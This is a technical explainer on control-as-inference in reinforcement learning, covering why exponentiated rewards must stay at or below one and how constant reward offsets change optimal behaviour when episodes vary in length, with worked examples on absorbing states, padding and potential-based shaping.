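# Why control-as-inference needs rewards bounded above, and how constant reward offsets change behaviour when episodes can end early

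## Rewards, episodes and the probability of being optimal

Control as inference recasts a decision problem as a probability problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour collects the most reward. In control as inference, we instead assume that the behaviour was optimal at every step and compute which actions would then be likely. Researchers use this method to derive learning algorithms and to infer what people want from what they do. It treats the exponential of a reward as a probability, which is valid only if no reward exceeds zero. When some rewards are larger, the usual fix is to subtract a constant from every reward, but whether this changes the optimal behaviour depends on how episodes end.

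### Decision processes and returns

The standard setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), which is a single number, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory ζ, the sequence of states and actions s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2 and so on.

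The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward. If a trajectory never ends, the return may be infinite, so many problems include a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. To keep the return finite, the definition in Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires either that γ is below 1 or that the number of steps has a finite limit.

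### How an episode ends

Many tasks come in episodes, such as a game, a race or a taxi ride. Some episodes always last the same number of steps. Others are variable-length, meaning that the number of steps depends on what the agent does. For example, an episode may end early because a walking robot falls over or a driver finds a short route. In variable-length episodes, adding a constant to every reward can change the agent's behaviour.

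*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes two ways an episode can stop. An episode terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, typically success or failure, and is truncated when a time limit cuts it off though it could have continued. After termination no reward remains, so the value of what follows is zero. After truncation, a learning algorithm should estimate the reward the agent would have gone on to receive. The paper's example is a race over a set number of laps. If the finishing line terminates the episode, the agent can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the line truncates the episode, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

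Time limits can also be part of the task, in which case reaching one is a form of termination. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated hopping robot with both kinds of limit. When the goal was to travel as far as possible within the limit and the agent could see how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall. When the limit was only a training device and the algorithm estimated the value of the state at each cut-off, an agent trained on 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps.

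Theory is simpler if no process ever stops. Authors therefore add an absorbing state, which the process enters at termination and never leaves, and which pays a reward of zero at every step. An episode with rewards 1, 1, 1 becomes the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., with the same sum. This convention makes zero the baseline against which every reward before termination is compared.

Levine (2018) points out in the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that discounting by γ is equivalent to changing the dynamics so that, at each step, the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of moving to an absorbing state with zero reward, whatever action it takes.

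### The optimality variable

Levine's construction attaches to each step a yes/no variable, O_t, where O_t = 1 means that step t was optimal. Its probability is

p(O_t = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ).

The positive number τ is the temperature. At τ = 1, a step with a reward of 0 has a probability of 1 of being optimal, a reward of −1 gives a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −5 gives 0.007.

Nobody observes O_t, and nothing in the decision problem requires the exponential. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes this as a modelling assumption, which theorists chose because the result matches a known family of learning algorithms. "Optimal" also does not mean that the trajectory succeeded at anything. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contrasts the construction with methods that learn from trajectories that reached a goal. Those methods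 condition on an event that either happened or did not, whereas conditioning on the optimality variables weights every trajectory according to its reward.

The weights follow from a short calculation. Take a problem with exactly T steps, and suppose that before anyone looks at the rewards all actions are equally likely. The joint probability of a trajectory ζ and of all T steps being optimal is then a product of three parts:

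- the dynamics, dyn(ζ), which is the probability of the starting state times the probability of each transition;
- the prior probability of the actions, a factor 1/|A| for each step, where |A| is the number of actions available;
- the optimality probabilities, a factor exp(r(s_t, a_t)/τ) for each step.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the last part becomes exp(R(ζ)/τ), where R(ζ) is the total reward. If every state offers the same number of actions, the prior contributes the same factor to every trajectory of T steps and cancels. Bayes' rule leaves

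p(ζ | O_1 = … = O_T = 1) = dyn(ζ) · exp(R(ζ)/τ) / Z.

The normaliser Z is the sum of the numerator over all trajectories, and it must be finite for the probabilities to add up to one. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, dyn(ζ) is the same for every trajectory that can occur, so their relative probabilities depend only on their returns. A trajectory whose return is higher than another's by Δ is then exp(Δ/τ) times as probable. At τ = 1, a return higher by 3 makes it about twenty times as probable.

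### Soft values and temperature

An agent in the middle of an episode needs the probability of each action now, given that this step and all later ones are optimal. Earlier steps don't matter once the current state is known, because the process is Markov. Levine calculates the action probabilities from backward messages. The message β(s, a) is the probability that every step from now to the end is optimal if the agent is in state s and takes action a. At the last step it is exp(r(s, a)/τ). The calculation then works backwards through the episode, combining the messages of the actions available in each state and multiplying by exp(r/τ) at each step. The probability of an action is its message divided by the sum of the messages of all the actions in that state.

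Taking logarithms turns the messages into something that a reinforcement learning researcher would recognise. Write Q(s, a) for τ log β(s, a), and V(s) for τ times the logarithm of the state's message. With deterministic dynamics,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/τ)

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ),

where the sum runs over the actions available in s. The first line is the ordinary Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. In the second line the logarithm of a sum of exponentials stands where the ordinary theory has a maximum over actions. V is the soft value function. It is never below the largest Q, and never above it by more than τ log |A|.

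Strictly, the message of a state is an average over actions under the uniform prior. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) uses this average, while Levine and Rawat drop the factor 1/|A| and use the sum, as above. The two versions differ by τ log |A| per step, which cancels when every trajectory has the same number of steps.

Levine shows that the resulting policy maximises expected return plus an entropy bonus of τ times the policy's entropy at each step. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, so the temperature τ sets how much reward the agent will give up to act randomly. As τ approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the choices become nearly deterministic. Dividing every reward by τ beforehand has the same effect as using a separate temperature, but a separate temperature makes the trade-off easier to see. When the outcomes of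 actions are random, exact conditioning makes lucky outcomes look more likely than they are, so Levine uses a variational version that holds the dynamics fixed and adjusts only the policy.

Suppose an episode lasts one step and offers two actions, left with a reward of −1 and right with a reward of −2.

| Temperature τ | exp(r/τ), left | exp(r/τ), right | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 | 0.993 |
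| 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.819 | 0.670 | 0.550 |

At τ = 1 the soft value of the starting state is log(0.368 + 0.135), or about −0.69, somewhat above the better action's reward of −1. The difference is the value of having a second option at that temperature. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so rewards of −11 and −12 would give the same last column.

### The same formula as a model of a person

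Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward that explains it. This is hard because people make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward under which their behaviour is exactly optimal. Many rewards also fit equally well, including a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is optimal.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both by choosing the most spread-out probability distribution over whole trajectories that matches the average features of the observed behaviour, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. For deterministic dynamics the solution is exp(R(ζ)) / Z, the formula above at τ = 1. Trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its return. The distribution over an agent's behaviour, given that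 its steps are "optimal" in Levine's sense, therefore also describes a demonstrator who mostly does well and sometimes does not.

They collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and modelled the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 road segments as states. Driving earns negative rewards, which stop at the destination, an absorbing state. On 7,403 trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The fitted rewards included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every segment, whatever its other features, which counts against routes made of many short roads.

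The distribution is over whole routes. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that uses only the best return available after each action would split the probability evenly at A, where the two actions tie, giving the lone route one half and the other two a quarter each. Soft values give each route one third because the shared branch leads to two good options, which makes its soft value τ log 2 higher than the lone route's. Multiplying in a uniform prior at each junction would bring back the half and the quarters, because the junctions do not all offer the same number of actions.

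Gleave and Toyer describe the demonstrator as a person who maximises return plus an entropy bonus, and whose poor actions are random mistakes. Every demonstration then has some probability, however clumsy it is, which is not true under a model of perfect behaviour. But this approach works only if mistakes look random. A driver who avoids a bridge because of a false belief about traffic will look like one who dislikes the bridge.

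Economists had reached the same choice rule in a different way. In their models, as Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see part of what makes it best, so the choices look random. If the unseen part follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are the same exponentials. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) also builds on this match. The method now works at a far larger scale than it did with taxis. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps route model with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

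The rewards so far have been zero or negative, as is natural for costs, but many tasks give positive rewards. Adding 3 to both rewards in the two-action example leaves the probability of left at 0.731, but exp(2) is about 7.4, which is too large to be a probability. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) notes that exp(reward) can exceed one and calls the exponential form harmless for the inference itself. Levine's remedy is to subtract the largest possible reward, which he says gives an "exactly equivalent" reward, and Rawat likewise holds that shifting a bounded reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Both are right for a choice that lasts one step. But a finished episode earns zero, and a shift applied only to the steps before termination does not change that zero. This leaves two questions, what happens when exp(reward) exceeds one and what else changes when the rewards are shifted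 to prevent it.

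## Why exp(reward) must not exceed one

The optimality variable has two possible values, so their probabilities must add up to one. If p(O_t = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ), then p(O_t = 0 | s, a) = 1 − exp(r(s, a)/τ), and any positive reward makes the second probability negative. At τ = 1, a reward of 2 gives 7.39 for "optimal" and −6.39 for "not optimal". The exponential is never negative, so the only condition is that exp(r/τ) is at most 1. Since τ is positive, r must be at most 0. Rewards have no lower limit, because a very negative reward such as −1000 still gives a valid probability, very close to zero.

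Levine requires rewards to be strictly negative, and so do Zhu and Boedecker (2026) in their lecture notes, *Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Rawat also allows a reward of zero, which gives a probability of exactly one. The condition caused no trouble in work that started from costs. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) assume that every cost C is at least zero and use exp(−ηC), where η is a positive constant that corresponds to 1/τ, so the exponent cannot be positive.

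### From single steps to whole episodes

If every reward is at most zero, the backward messages are probabilities too. The proof works backwards from the last step, T, where each action's message is exp(r/τ) and so lies between 0 and 1. Now suppose all action messages at step t + 1 lie between 0 and 1.

- The message of a state at step t + 1 is the average of its action messages under the action prior, so it also lies between 0 and 1.
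- The message of an action at step t is exp(r/τ) times the average message of the states that might follow. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and so does their product.

The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first. A soft value is τ times the logarithm of a message. Since each message is a probability, its logarithm is never positive, so all soft values are at most zero.

This proof needs the average over actions, because the sum that Levine and Rawat use can exceed one. If two actions both have a reward of 0 at the last step, the average message is 1 and the soft value is 0, but the sum is 2 and the soft value is τ log 2. With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral. If an action can be any number between 0 and 10 and every action has a reward of −1, then at τ = 1 the integral is 10 × 0.368 = 3.68, which gives a soft value of +1.30 although every reward is negative.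 Dividing by the length of the interval brings the message back to 0.368. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) includes this division by setting the prior density to one over the volume of the action set. The volume must then be finite, so Rawlik and colleagues require a finite or bounded action set for a uniform prior.

For a single choice, *Alliance of Stochastic Routing and Reinforcement Fusion for Multi-Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a tighter result: the soft value lies between the average reward under the prior and the largest reward. Its worked example has two options with equal prior probability, rewards of 1 and −0.1, and a temperature of 0.8. The average of the exponentiated rewards is 2.19, which cannot be a probability, but the resulting choice probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 are valid. Subtracting 1 from both rewards lowers the average to 0.63 and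 does not change the choice probabilities.

### Subtracting the largest reward

Levine's repair does the same whenever the rewards have a largest value: the best reward becomes 0 and the rest become negative. Write b for the number subtracted, which makes the offset c equal to −b. Take two actions with rewards of 2 and 0, at τ = 1:

| | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Probability of choosing the better action |
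|---|---|---|---|
| exp(r) | 7.39 | 1 | 7.39/8.39 = 0.881 |
| exp(r − 2) | 1 | 0.135 | 1/1.135 = 0.881 |

Both entries have shrunk by the same factor, 7.39, so their ratio is the same as before.

The same holds for whole episodes if all of them last exactly T steps. Adding c to every reward changes the return of a trajectory ζ from R(ζ) to R(ζ) + cT, and its exponentiated return becomes

exp((R(ζ) + cT)/τ) = exp(cT/τ) · exp(R(ζ)/τ).

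The factor exp(cT/τ) is the same for every trajectory ζ. It therefore also multiplies the normaliser Z, and dividing by Z cancels it. With c = −2, T = 10 and τ = 1, every weight becomes about 490 million times smaller, but the trajectory probabilities do not change.

The argument holds for random dynamics because the shift does not change dyn(ζ). It also holds for Levine's variational version, where the shift adds cT to the expected return of every policy and nothing to its entropy, so the best policy does not change. The offset can vary with the step number, since every trajectory still gains the same total. The proof requires all trajectories to have the same length T, so it does not cover variable-length episodes.

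### What the bound does in a sampler

The numbers between 0 and 1 can be read as acceptance probabilities in rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution known only up to a constant. Suppose we run the process with actions drawn from the prior, accept each step with probability exp((r − b)/τ), and discard the whole trajectory at the first rejection. O_t = 1 means that step t was accepted. A trajectory survives all T steps with probability exp((R(ζ) − bT)/τ), so the survivors follow exactly the distribution that control as inference defines, conditional on every step being optimal.

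A probability cannot be 7.39, so the sampler needs b to be at least as large as the largest reward. A larger b is also valid but wasteful. Suppose that every step offers the same two actions, with rewards of 2 and 0, that the prior is uniform, and that episodes last ten steps.

| b | Accept a step with reward 2 | Accept a step with reward 0 | Share of better actions among survivors | Trajectories that survive |
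|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (capped, from 2.72) | 0.368 | 0.731 | 1 in 45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.135 | 0.881 | 1 in 290 |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.881 | 1 in 6.3 million |

With b = 3 the sampler still gives the right answer, but needs about 22,000 times as many attempts as with b = 2. With b = 1 it keeps more trajectories but gives the wrong answer, because capping the first probability at one removes part of the better action's advantage. So if b has to be a guess, it is safer to guess too high, although the number of extra attempts this requires grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

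### Rewards without a known maximum

If a reward has no upper bound, subtracting a constant cannot keep exp(reward) at or below one. Suppose the state x is an account balance that can grow without limit, and the reward equals x. For any constant b we subtract, a balance of b + 1 still has a reward of 1, so its "probability" at τ = 1 is exp(1) ≈ 2.72. Capping the reward would give it an upper bound, but the agent would then be indifferent between all balances above the cap.

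Another option is to replace the exponential with a function that stays between 0 and 1. *Not all uncertainty is alike* does this for rewards with normally distributed noise, which have no upper limit. It sets the probability of optimality to the logistic sigmoid of the discounted reward, which is 1/(1 + exp(−r)) for an undiscounted reward r. Every reward then gives a valid probability, but adding a constant to the rewards changes the action probabilities even in a one-step problem. Rewards of 2 and 0 give 0.881 and 0.5, so the better action has a probability of 0.64. Subtracting 2 from both rewards gives 0.5 and 0.119, which raises the better action's probability to 0.81. The exponential is the only continuous function for which adding a constant to the rewards always leaves the ratios between the probabilities of optimality unchanged.

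The paper also tests the exponential on the same unbounded rewards. Inference works here because a normal distribution has tails thin enough that the average of exp(r) is finite. The task was to choose repeatedly among four slot machines whose average payouts drift over time. Each of 1,000 runs lasted 200 plays, and the score was regret, the discounted reward lost compared with the best choices. The table shows results for three settings.

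| Rule | Mixed machines | Machines differ mainly in payout noise | Machines differ mainly in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 164 | 197 | 551 |
| Never explores | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| Sigmoid | 39 | 74 | 103 |

The exponential did worst everywhere, but the paper does not attribute this to values above one. The amount of noise in the payouts enters the exponential's backward message only as a constant factor, which cancels. The rule therefore does not reduce a machine's exploration bonus when its payouts are noisy, even though noisy payouts reveal less. The same cancellation makes a reward shift harmless, but it also removes information about noise that the agent needed. However, the comparison is not a clean test of the two functions, because the sigmoid rule also halves its exploration bonus and the exponential rule does not.

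In other problems a largest reward exists but nobody knows it. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, define the probability of optimality as exp((r − b)/τ), with b the largest reward. For whole futures they use exp((Q − B)/τ), where B is the largest possible value, and they note that B is generally unknown. This does not matter for the policy given O = 1, because B appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

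exp((Q − B)/τ) / exp((V − B)/τ) = exp((Q − V)/τ).

But their method also uses the policy given O = 0, since it trains a robot to move towards optimal trajectories and away from non-optimal ones. That policy contains the ratio

(1 − exp((Q − B)/τ)) / (1 − exp((V − B)/τ)),

from which B does not cancel. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa remove it by multiplying the training signal, which is the difference between the two ratios, by the second denominator. This leaves exp((Q − V)/τ) − 1, with no B in it. The multiplier is always positive, so it never reverses the direction of an update. It does depend on the state, through V, so it changes how much each state counts in training. In particular, states with values close to the maximum lose the extra weight that the original formula gave them.

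In *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) keep the term that depends on the bound B and study its effect. At high temperatures, the size of an update is roughly −log((B − Q)/(B − V)). Suppose a state has a value V of 0.8 and the agent finds an action with a value Q of 0.9. The update is 0.69 if B is 1, but only 0.087, about an eighth as large, if B is 2. So the bound affects learning whenever an algorithm uses the probability of being non-optimal.

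Takahashi and colleagues split each reward into a positive part and a negative part, and learn a separate value function and policy for each. They chose this over estimating the upper bound from the rewards seen so far, because the estimate would tend to be too low and would have to change often to keep the probabilities valid, which could make learning unstable. The negative part has a known upper bound of zero. Since the positive part is instead bounded below by zero, they reverse the definition and use the exponential as the probability of being non-optimal, which is 1 at a value of zero and falls as the value rises.

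In a test with a real robot hand, controllers trained with the resulting method turned a valve to within 45 degrees of the target in 41 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 for the conventional method. This shows that the workaround is usable, but with only five trained controllers per method, it is weak evidence that the workaround is better.

### Potentials instead of probabilities

We can also drop the bound by using an undirected graphical model. Each factor in the construction so far is a probability, so it cannot exceed one. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) defines an undirected model as a product of non-negative functions, called potentials, divided by the sum of that product over all possible configurations. A single potential can be as large as we like, because only the result of the division has to be a probability.

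Levine applies this by giving each step a potential of exp(r) if O_t = 1 and zero if O_t = 0. He points out that the value for O_t = 0 makes no difference because the inference always conditions on O_t = 1. We can then remove the optimality variables and attach the potential exp(r/τ) directly to each state and action. In the earlier example, the potentials 7.39 and 1 sum to 8.39, and dividing by that gives 0.881 and 0.119 without subtracting anything. The other calculations stay the same.

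The only remaining condition is that the normaliser is finite. This always holds if there are finitely many trajectories and every reward is finite. With unbounded rewards, it holds only if large rewards become rare quickly enough. If the reward of a one-step episode follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of exp(r) is 1.65. If it follows an exponential distribution with mean 2, the average is infinite, so the probabilities do not exist at τ = 1. The normaliser can also be infinite with bounded rewards if episodes can be arbitrarily long.

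Without the bound, exp(reward) cannot always be read as the probability that a step was optimal. A potential of 7.39 is not a valid probability, the backward messages can exceed one, and "the probability that this step was not optimal" is undefined. This does not matter for most uses, but the two robot-learning methods above depend on that probability, so they still need a bound.

### Is it the probability that an action is optimal?

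Even when exp(r/τ) is a valid probability, it may not be the probability that an action is optimal. For example, if a one-step problem has two actions with known rewards of 2 and 0, the first is optimal and the second is not, so the true probabilities are 1 and 0. The model's values depend on an arbitrary choice of b. With b = 2, they are 1 and 0.135. With b = 3, which is equally valid, they are 0.368 and 0.050, so the model gives the best action a less than one-half probability of being optimal.

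O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, raise a different objection. An agent that is still learning does not know which action is best, and it could use the true probability that each action is optimal to decide what to try. They show with a small example that the exponential of the reward does not give this probability. Of N actions, action 1 gives a reward of 1, action 2 is equally likely to give +2 in every episode or −2 in every episode, and all the others give slightly less than 1. Actions 1 and 2 each have a probability of one half of being the best, and the others have no chance.

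The exponential method uses each action's expected reward, which is 0 for action 2. With ten actions, τ = 1 and a shortfall of 0.001 for the others, action 2 gets a probability of about 4%, and the eight actions that cannot be optimal get 85% in total. Subtracting 2 from every reward would satisfy the bound without changing these percentages.

An agent that plans perfectly tries action 2 immediately and loses an expected total of 1.5 over all episodes. Thompson sampling, which picks each action according to its true probability of being optimal, loses 2.5. The exponential method's loss grows in proportion to N even at the best temperature, and O'Donoghue and colleagues expect it to grow exponentially at a typical temperature.

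K-learning is a modest change that averages the exponential over the agent's beliefs, instead of taking the exponential of the average. At τ = 1 this raises the weight of action 2 from 1 to 3.76, above the 2.72 of action 1, so the agent tries the uncertain action more often. An added constant still cancels, so the problem in this example came from ignoring uncertainty, not from using an exponential.

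*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) defines a true probability of optimality for problems with many steps. A state and action are optimal at a given step if optimal actions led to that state and the action is optimal there. The probability of optimality is the probability of this event given the agent's beliefs.

In the example, a chain of L states ends in a reward of +1 or −1, each equally likely. At every state the agent can move on for a tiny negative reward or leave with a reward of zero. Under the exponential method, the agent moves on with probability one half at each state, so the average number of episodes needed to reach the end doubles with each added state. With 20 states, the agent must move on 19 times in a row, which takes about half a million episodes on average.

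Under the true probability, the agent also moves on from the first state half the time. After that it always continues, because moving on from the first state is optimal only if the final reward is +1. It therefore takes two episodes on average to reach the end. If the agent instead samples the action at each state independently, from the probability that the action is optimal without conditioning on the earlier steps, it does as badly as the exponential method.

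Defenders of the exponential can reply that it need not be a true probability. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes the definition as a "mathematical trick" that makes the logarithm of the probability equal to the reward, so that maximising reward becomes a maximum-likelihood problem. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that the "probabilities" can serve as dummy variables in deriving an algorithm, and that such algorithms perform very well where exploration is easy.

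This reply answers the objection about the arbitrary level when all trajectories have the same number of steps, because the policy uses only ratios and the choice of b does not affect them. If trajectories differ in length, the choice of b changes the ratios between them. The objection about uncertainty remains in either case, because in the ten-action example the ratios themselves are a poor guide to what to try.

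## Why a constant shift matters when episodes differ in length

Adding a constant offset c to the reward at every step multiplies the weight of a T-step trajectory by exp(cT/τ). This factor cancels only if every trajectory has the same length. When episodes vary in length, the offset changes how likely short trajectories are relative to long ones.

### How an offset changes the odds

Compare a trajectory ζ1 of T1 steps with a trajectory ζ2 of T2 steps. Suppose for now that the dynamics are deterministic and that both trajectories have the same prior weight. The logarithm of the odds between them, or log-odds, is then

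log(p(ζ1)/p(ζ2)) = (R(ζ1) − R(ζ2))/τ.

Adding c to the reward of every step before termination adds cT1 to the first return and cT2 to the second. The log-odds therefore change by

c(T1 − T2)/τ.

The normaliser changes too, but it divides both probabilities and so has no effect on their ratio.

A positive offset favours longer trajectories and a negative offset favours shorter ones. The odds change exponentially with the difference in length. At τ = 1 and c = −1, each extra step divides a trajectory's odds by 2.72, and ten extra steps divide them by about 22,000. Trajectories of the same length keep their relative odds, so the offset only moves probability between trajectories of different lengths.

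Random dynamics and unequal priors add terms to the log-odds, but those terms do not contain c. However, a uniform prior over |A| actions itself acts as an offset of −τ log |A|, because it multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1/|A| at each step. In variable-length episodes, a soft value that averages over actions therefore favours short trajectories more than one that sums over actions.

In Levine's variational version, which compares whole policies, the offset adds c times the expected number of steps to a policy's expected return. This does not change how policies rank if the episode ends at random, with a probability that the agent cannot influence. For example, when the discount stands for a chance of 1 − γ of entering the absorbing state at each step, every policy lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. Under exact conditioning, the offset matters even when episodes end at random. Given that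 every step was optimal, a negative offset makes it more likely that the episode ended early, so the agent gives later rewards less weight than it would without the offset.

With explicit discounting, an offset that the agent receives for T steps is worth

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

at the start of the episode. This still depends on T, but less strongly. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 63.4c for an episode of 100 steps and almost 100c for one of 1,000 steps. The difference is 36.6c, compared with 900c without discounting.

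Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) state in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that a constant shift is sure to preserve the optimal policies when all possible trajectories from any given state have the same length. Tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that never end both meet this condition. Their counterexample is a grid where every move gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 changes the reward for each move to +1, and any optimal policy then avoids the goal.

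### A four-step task

Suppose an agent can complete a task in four steps, with rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +5, or give up in one step with a reward of 0. The returns are 2 and 0. With τ = 1 and equal prior weights, the task route has probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + 1) ≈ 7.39/8.39 ≈ 0.88.

The reward of 5 violates the bound, so we subtract 5 from every reward. The task route now has rewards of −6, −6, −6 and 0, which add up to −18, while giving up has a return of −5. The log-odds of the task route fall by 5 × (4 − 1) = 15, from 2 to −13, so its probability is now about 2 in a million.

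A much smaller shift is enough to reverse the preference:

| Subtracted from each step | Return, task | Return, giving up | Log-odds | Probability of the task route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2/3 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | −18 | −5 | −13 | 0.000002 |

If the longer trajectory ζ1 has the higher return, the preference flips when we subtract more than

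(R(ζ1) − R(ζ2))/(T1 − T2),

which is its extra return per extra step. In the example this is 2/3. The temperature does not appear in the formula, so an agent that simply maximises its return switches at the same point. A higher temperature only makes the change more gradual. At τ = 5, subtracting 5 lowers the probability of the task route from 0.60 to 0.07.

The bound requires us to subtract at least 5 here, so no offset can satisfy it and also preserve the preference. In other tasks, an offset can do both. For example, if giving up carried a penalty of 20, the preference would flip at an offset of 22/3, or about 7.3, so subtracting 5 would still leave the task route ahead by 7.

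A constant shift can reverse an agent's preference between outcomes even when failure carries a large penalty. In a delivery task that Knox and colleagues designed, the episode ends with a reward of +50 at the destination or −50 if the agent runs into a sheep, and each step on ordinary road gives −1. Suppose the destination is three steps away and a sheep is one step away. The returns are 48 for the destination and −50 for the sheep. Subtracting 50 from every reward changes them to −102 and −100, so an agent that maximises its return now runs into the sheep.

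### The reward for being finished

The reversal happens because we subtracted 5 from the steps before termination but left the reward of the absorbing state at 0. Since exp(0) = 1, every step from termination onwards is optimal with probability 1 under the model. Before the shift, a reward of 0 lay between the −1 of an ordinary step and the +5 of success. The shift creates termination bias because it makes 0 the highest reward, equalled only by steps that originally earned +5.

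We can also see this in the rejection sampler from the previous section, which accepts each step with probability exp((r − b)/τ). With b = 5, it accepts each of the first three steps of the task with probability 0.0025 and the last with probability 1, so it accepts the whole route about 1.5 times in 100 million. It accepts the step of giving up with probability 0.0067, and then accepts every absorbing step.

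An offset can also arise unintentionally, because any amount the agent receives at each step before termination, but not afterwards, has the same effect. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) points this out for the entropy bonus. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about imitation learning, where many algorithms implicitly give the absorbing state a reward of zero while a discriminator sets the rewards before it.

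### Shifting the absorbing state as well

We can fix this by applying the offset to the absorbing state too. Giving up takes one step, so we add three absorbing steps to make it as long as the task route. Each absorbing step now has a reward of −5.

| Route | Rewards after the shift | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Task | −6, −6, −6, 0 | −18 |
| Giving up, then three absorbing steps | −5, −5, −5, −5 | −20 |

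The gap is 2 again, which restores the probability of 0.88. The rewards satisfy the bound because none exceeds zero. In the sampler, an episode that gives up must now pass four tests instead of one. It passes all four about 2 times in a billion, 7.39 times less often than an episode that takes the task route.

Padding works because it turns the problem back into one with fixed-length episodes. The common length does not matter as long as both routes fit within it. If we pad both routes to ten steps, for example, the returns are −48 and −50.

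If the process has no last step, a negative offset on the absorbing state makes both returns infinitely negative, so we need a discount. An absorbing state that pays c for ever adds γ^T · c/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that terminates after T steps. Adding the offset on those T steps gives

c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + γ^T · c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ).

T has dropped out, so every trajectory gains the same amount.

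A program can do this without simulating the absorbing steps by adding their value to the reward of the last real step. Kostrikov and colleagues write the return from that step onwards as r_T + γr_a/(1 − γ), where r_T is the reward of the last step and r_a is the reward of the absorbing state. If the original absorbing reward is 0 and we know the offset c, then r_a = c. Their method instead learns r_a from demonstrations.

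### The offset as a shaping reward

The same correction follows from a theorem about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged. Assign a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state, and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

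to the reward of every step from s to s′. Extra rewards of this form never change the optimal policies, and any other form changes them in at least some tasks.

The proof rests on a cancellation, which Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out for episodes that end. Suppose an episode starts in state s_0 and ends N steps later in state s_N. When we add up the discounted extra rewards, the potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This leaves

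shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The last term is the same for all trajectories that start in s_0, so it cannot affect the choice between them, but γ^N Φ(s_N) can, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends. Grześ therefore requires the potential to be zero in the state where the episode ends. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also states the theorem with a potential of zero at absorbing terminal states.

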